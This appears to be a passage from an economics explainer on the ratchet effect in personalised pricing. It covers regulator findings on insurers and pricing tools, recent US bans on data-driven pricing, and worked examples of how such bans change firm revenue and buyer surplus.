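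The US Federal Trade Commission has studied pricing based on data closer to purchase history. In January 2025, its staff published early findings from documents it had demanded from companies that supply pricing tools. These companies could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in her cart. The staff used hypothetical examples to illustrate the resulting prices, so the findings show what sellers can do but not how often they do it.

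### Prices that follow a customer's own purchases

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, found that many home and motor insurers raised premiums year after year for customers who kept renewing. It estimated that six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. Insurers had learned who was unlikely to leave. Customers do not seem to have hidden this, since those who foresaw the increase could have shopped around. The finding therefore supports the premise that firms lack commitment more than the premise that buyers hold back.

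Employers also reset terms after good performance. *The Ratchet Effect* reports strong evidence from nine annual surveys of managers (2011 to 2019) that firms raise a manager's targets after a good year. It shows that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. If a manager's business has permanently improved, a higher target may be no harder to reach than the old one, so it need not discourage the manager.

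Automated systems can create the same problem even if nobody decides to exploit a customer. In the Columbia Business School article, Doval describes online auctions in which an algorithm uses past bids to set the reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. She says the algorithm tends to raise the reserve when bidders bid high, so they lower their bids. Advertisers who bid in such auctions every day have more to gain from learning how the algorithm responds than a shopper who buys shoes twice a year.

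An audit could detect a ratchet only by comparing accounts that are alike except for what they have bought, and recording the prices each is later offered. The Instacart study compared many shoppers at one moment, which showed that prices differ but not that past purchases caused the differences. Little public evidence links purchases to later prices, so nobody knows how common the ratchet is in retail.

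### Laws that could replace a promise

A law might provide the commitment that a firm cannot make on its own. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers. It requires a notice next to any price that an algorithm has set using the customer's personal data, but it leaves the firm free to set the price.

In the selling example, the notice would come too late, after the buyer has revealed her type. The firm has no data in the first period, so it could sell at 2 without a notice. In the second period, it could show one beside the price it has chosen from her record, and she will accept any price up to her value. She could still learn from the notice to expect such prices in future, which would move the firm from the bottom of the last table towards the top.

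Bans on using personal data to set prices come closer to giving firms commitment. In June 2026, Connecticut became the second state, after Maryland, to bar retailers from using personally identifiable data to customise prices (Silverstein 2026, *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing*). New Jersey and Seattle have since passed their own laws. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council approved a ban that, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*, forbids companies to use personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods and services.

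New York State's legislature passed its own ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the bill does not restrict digital price tags. These tags let a shop change a price for everyone at once, so no single buyer has a reason to hide. In mid-November Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill and could still ask for changes. Consumer Reports warned that a state law might override the city's.

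Consumer Reports objected that an exception in the city's bill lets shops use shopping histories to give shoppers different discounts. A shop could, for instance, withhold a discount on diapers from someone whose late-night rush orders suggest a desperate parent. In the selling example, the firm could set a list price of 2 for everyone and send a coupon worth 1 to buyers who refused last time. Buyers would face the same prices as without a ban, so the ratchet effect would remain. High types would hold back as before, and the firm would still earn 2.64.

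Courts may also limit these laws. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a state rule that bars landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. The judge held that the recommendations are commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects to some degree, and called the decision a "close call". In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Devlin expects the reasoning to reach laws on personalised pricing, including the One Fair Price Act. Such laws would then need a reasonable fit with their goals. A firm relying on such a law as its promise would have to worry that the law might not last.

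### What a ban does for the firm

A firm that faces far-sighted buyers gains from an effective ban. In the selling example, the ban would put the firm in the same position as the rental firm that cannot recognise its customers, and its revenue would rise from 2.64 to 3.04. When low types move up to the high value with probability 0.2, revenue would rise from 2.67 to 2.97.

The result reverses when buyers are short-sighted. Loginova and Taylor compare a returning buyer with a benchmark in which the firm learns from one customer and sells to another with the same demand, so neither customer gains by hiding their value. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5 and every probability of the high value is equally likely. In the benchmark, the firm does best to open at 1 and set its second price according to whether the first customer buys. It earns 1.08 over the two periods, compared with 1 if it ignores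 that purchase decision. If the same buyer returns and looks ahead, the firm earns 1 at best. A ban on adjusting the price to past purchases would therefore cost the firm 0.08 in the benchmark and nothing with the returning buyer.

A retailer that believes its customers look ahead should welcome such a law, or at least not mind it. A retailer that lobbies against it may believe that its customers do not look ahead, although it may also want to use location and other data that the ratchet effect does not affect.

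Buyers do not always share the gain. When the second period has a weight of 0.9, high types pay 2 and keep nothing with or without the ban, so the whole increase of 0.40 goes to the firm. When the weight is 0.5 and there is no ban, the firm charges 1.5 in the first period to get high types to reveal themselves, and each of them keeps 0.5. A ban would let the firm charge 2 in both periods. Its revenue would rise from 2.10 to 2.40, high types would lose 0.40 per buyer in the market, and low types would no longer get the good in the second period.

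A seller of a durable good gains nothing from such a ban, because it needs no personal data to lower its price over time.
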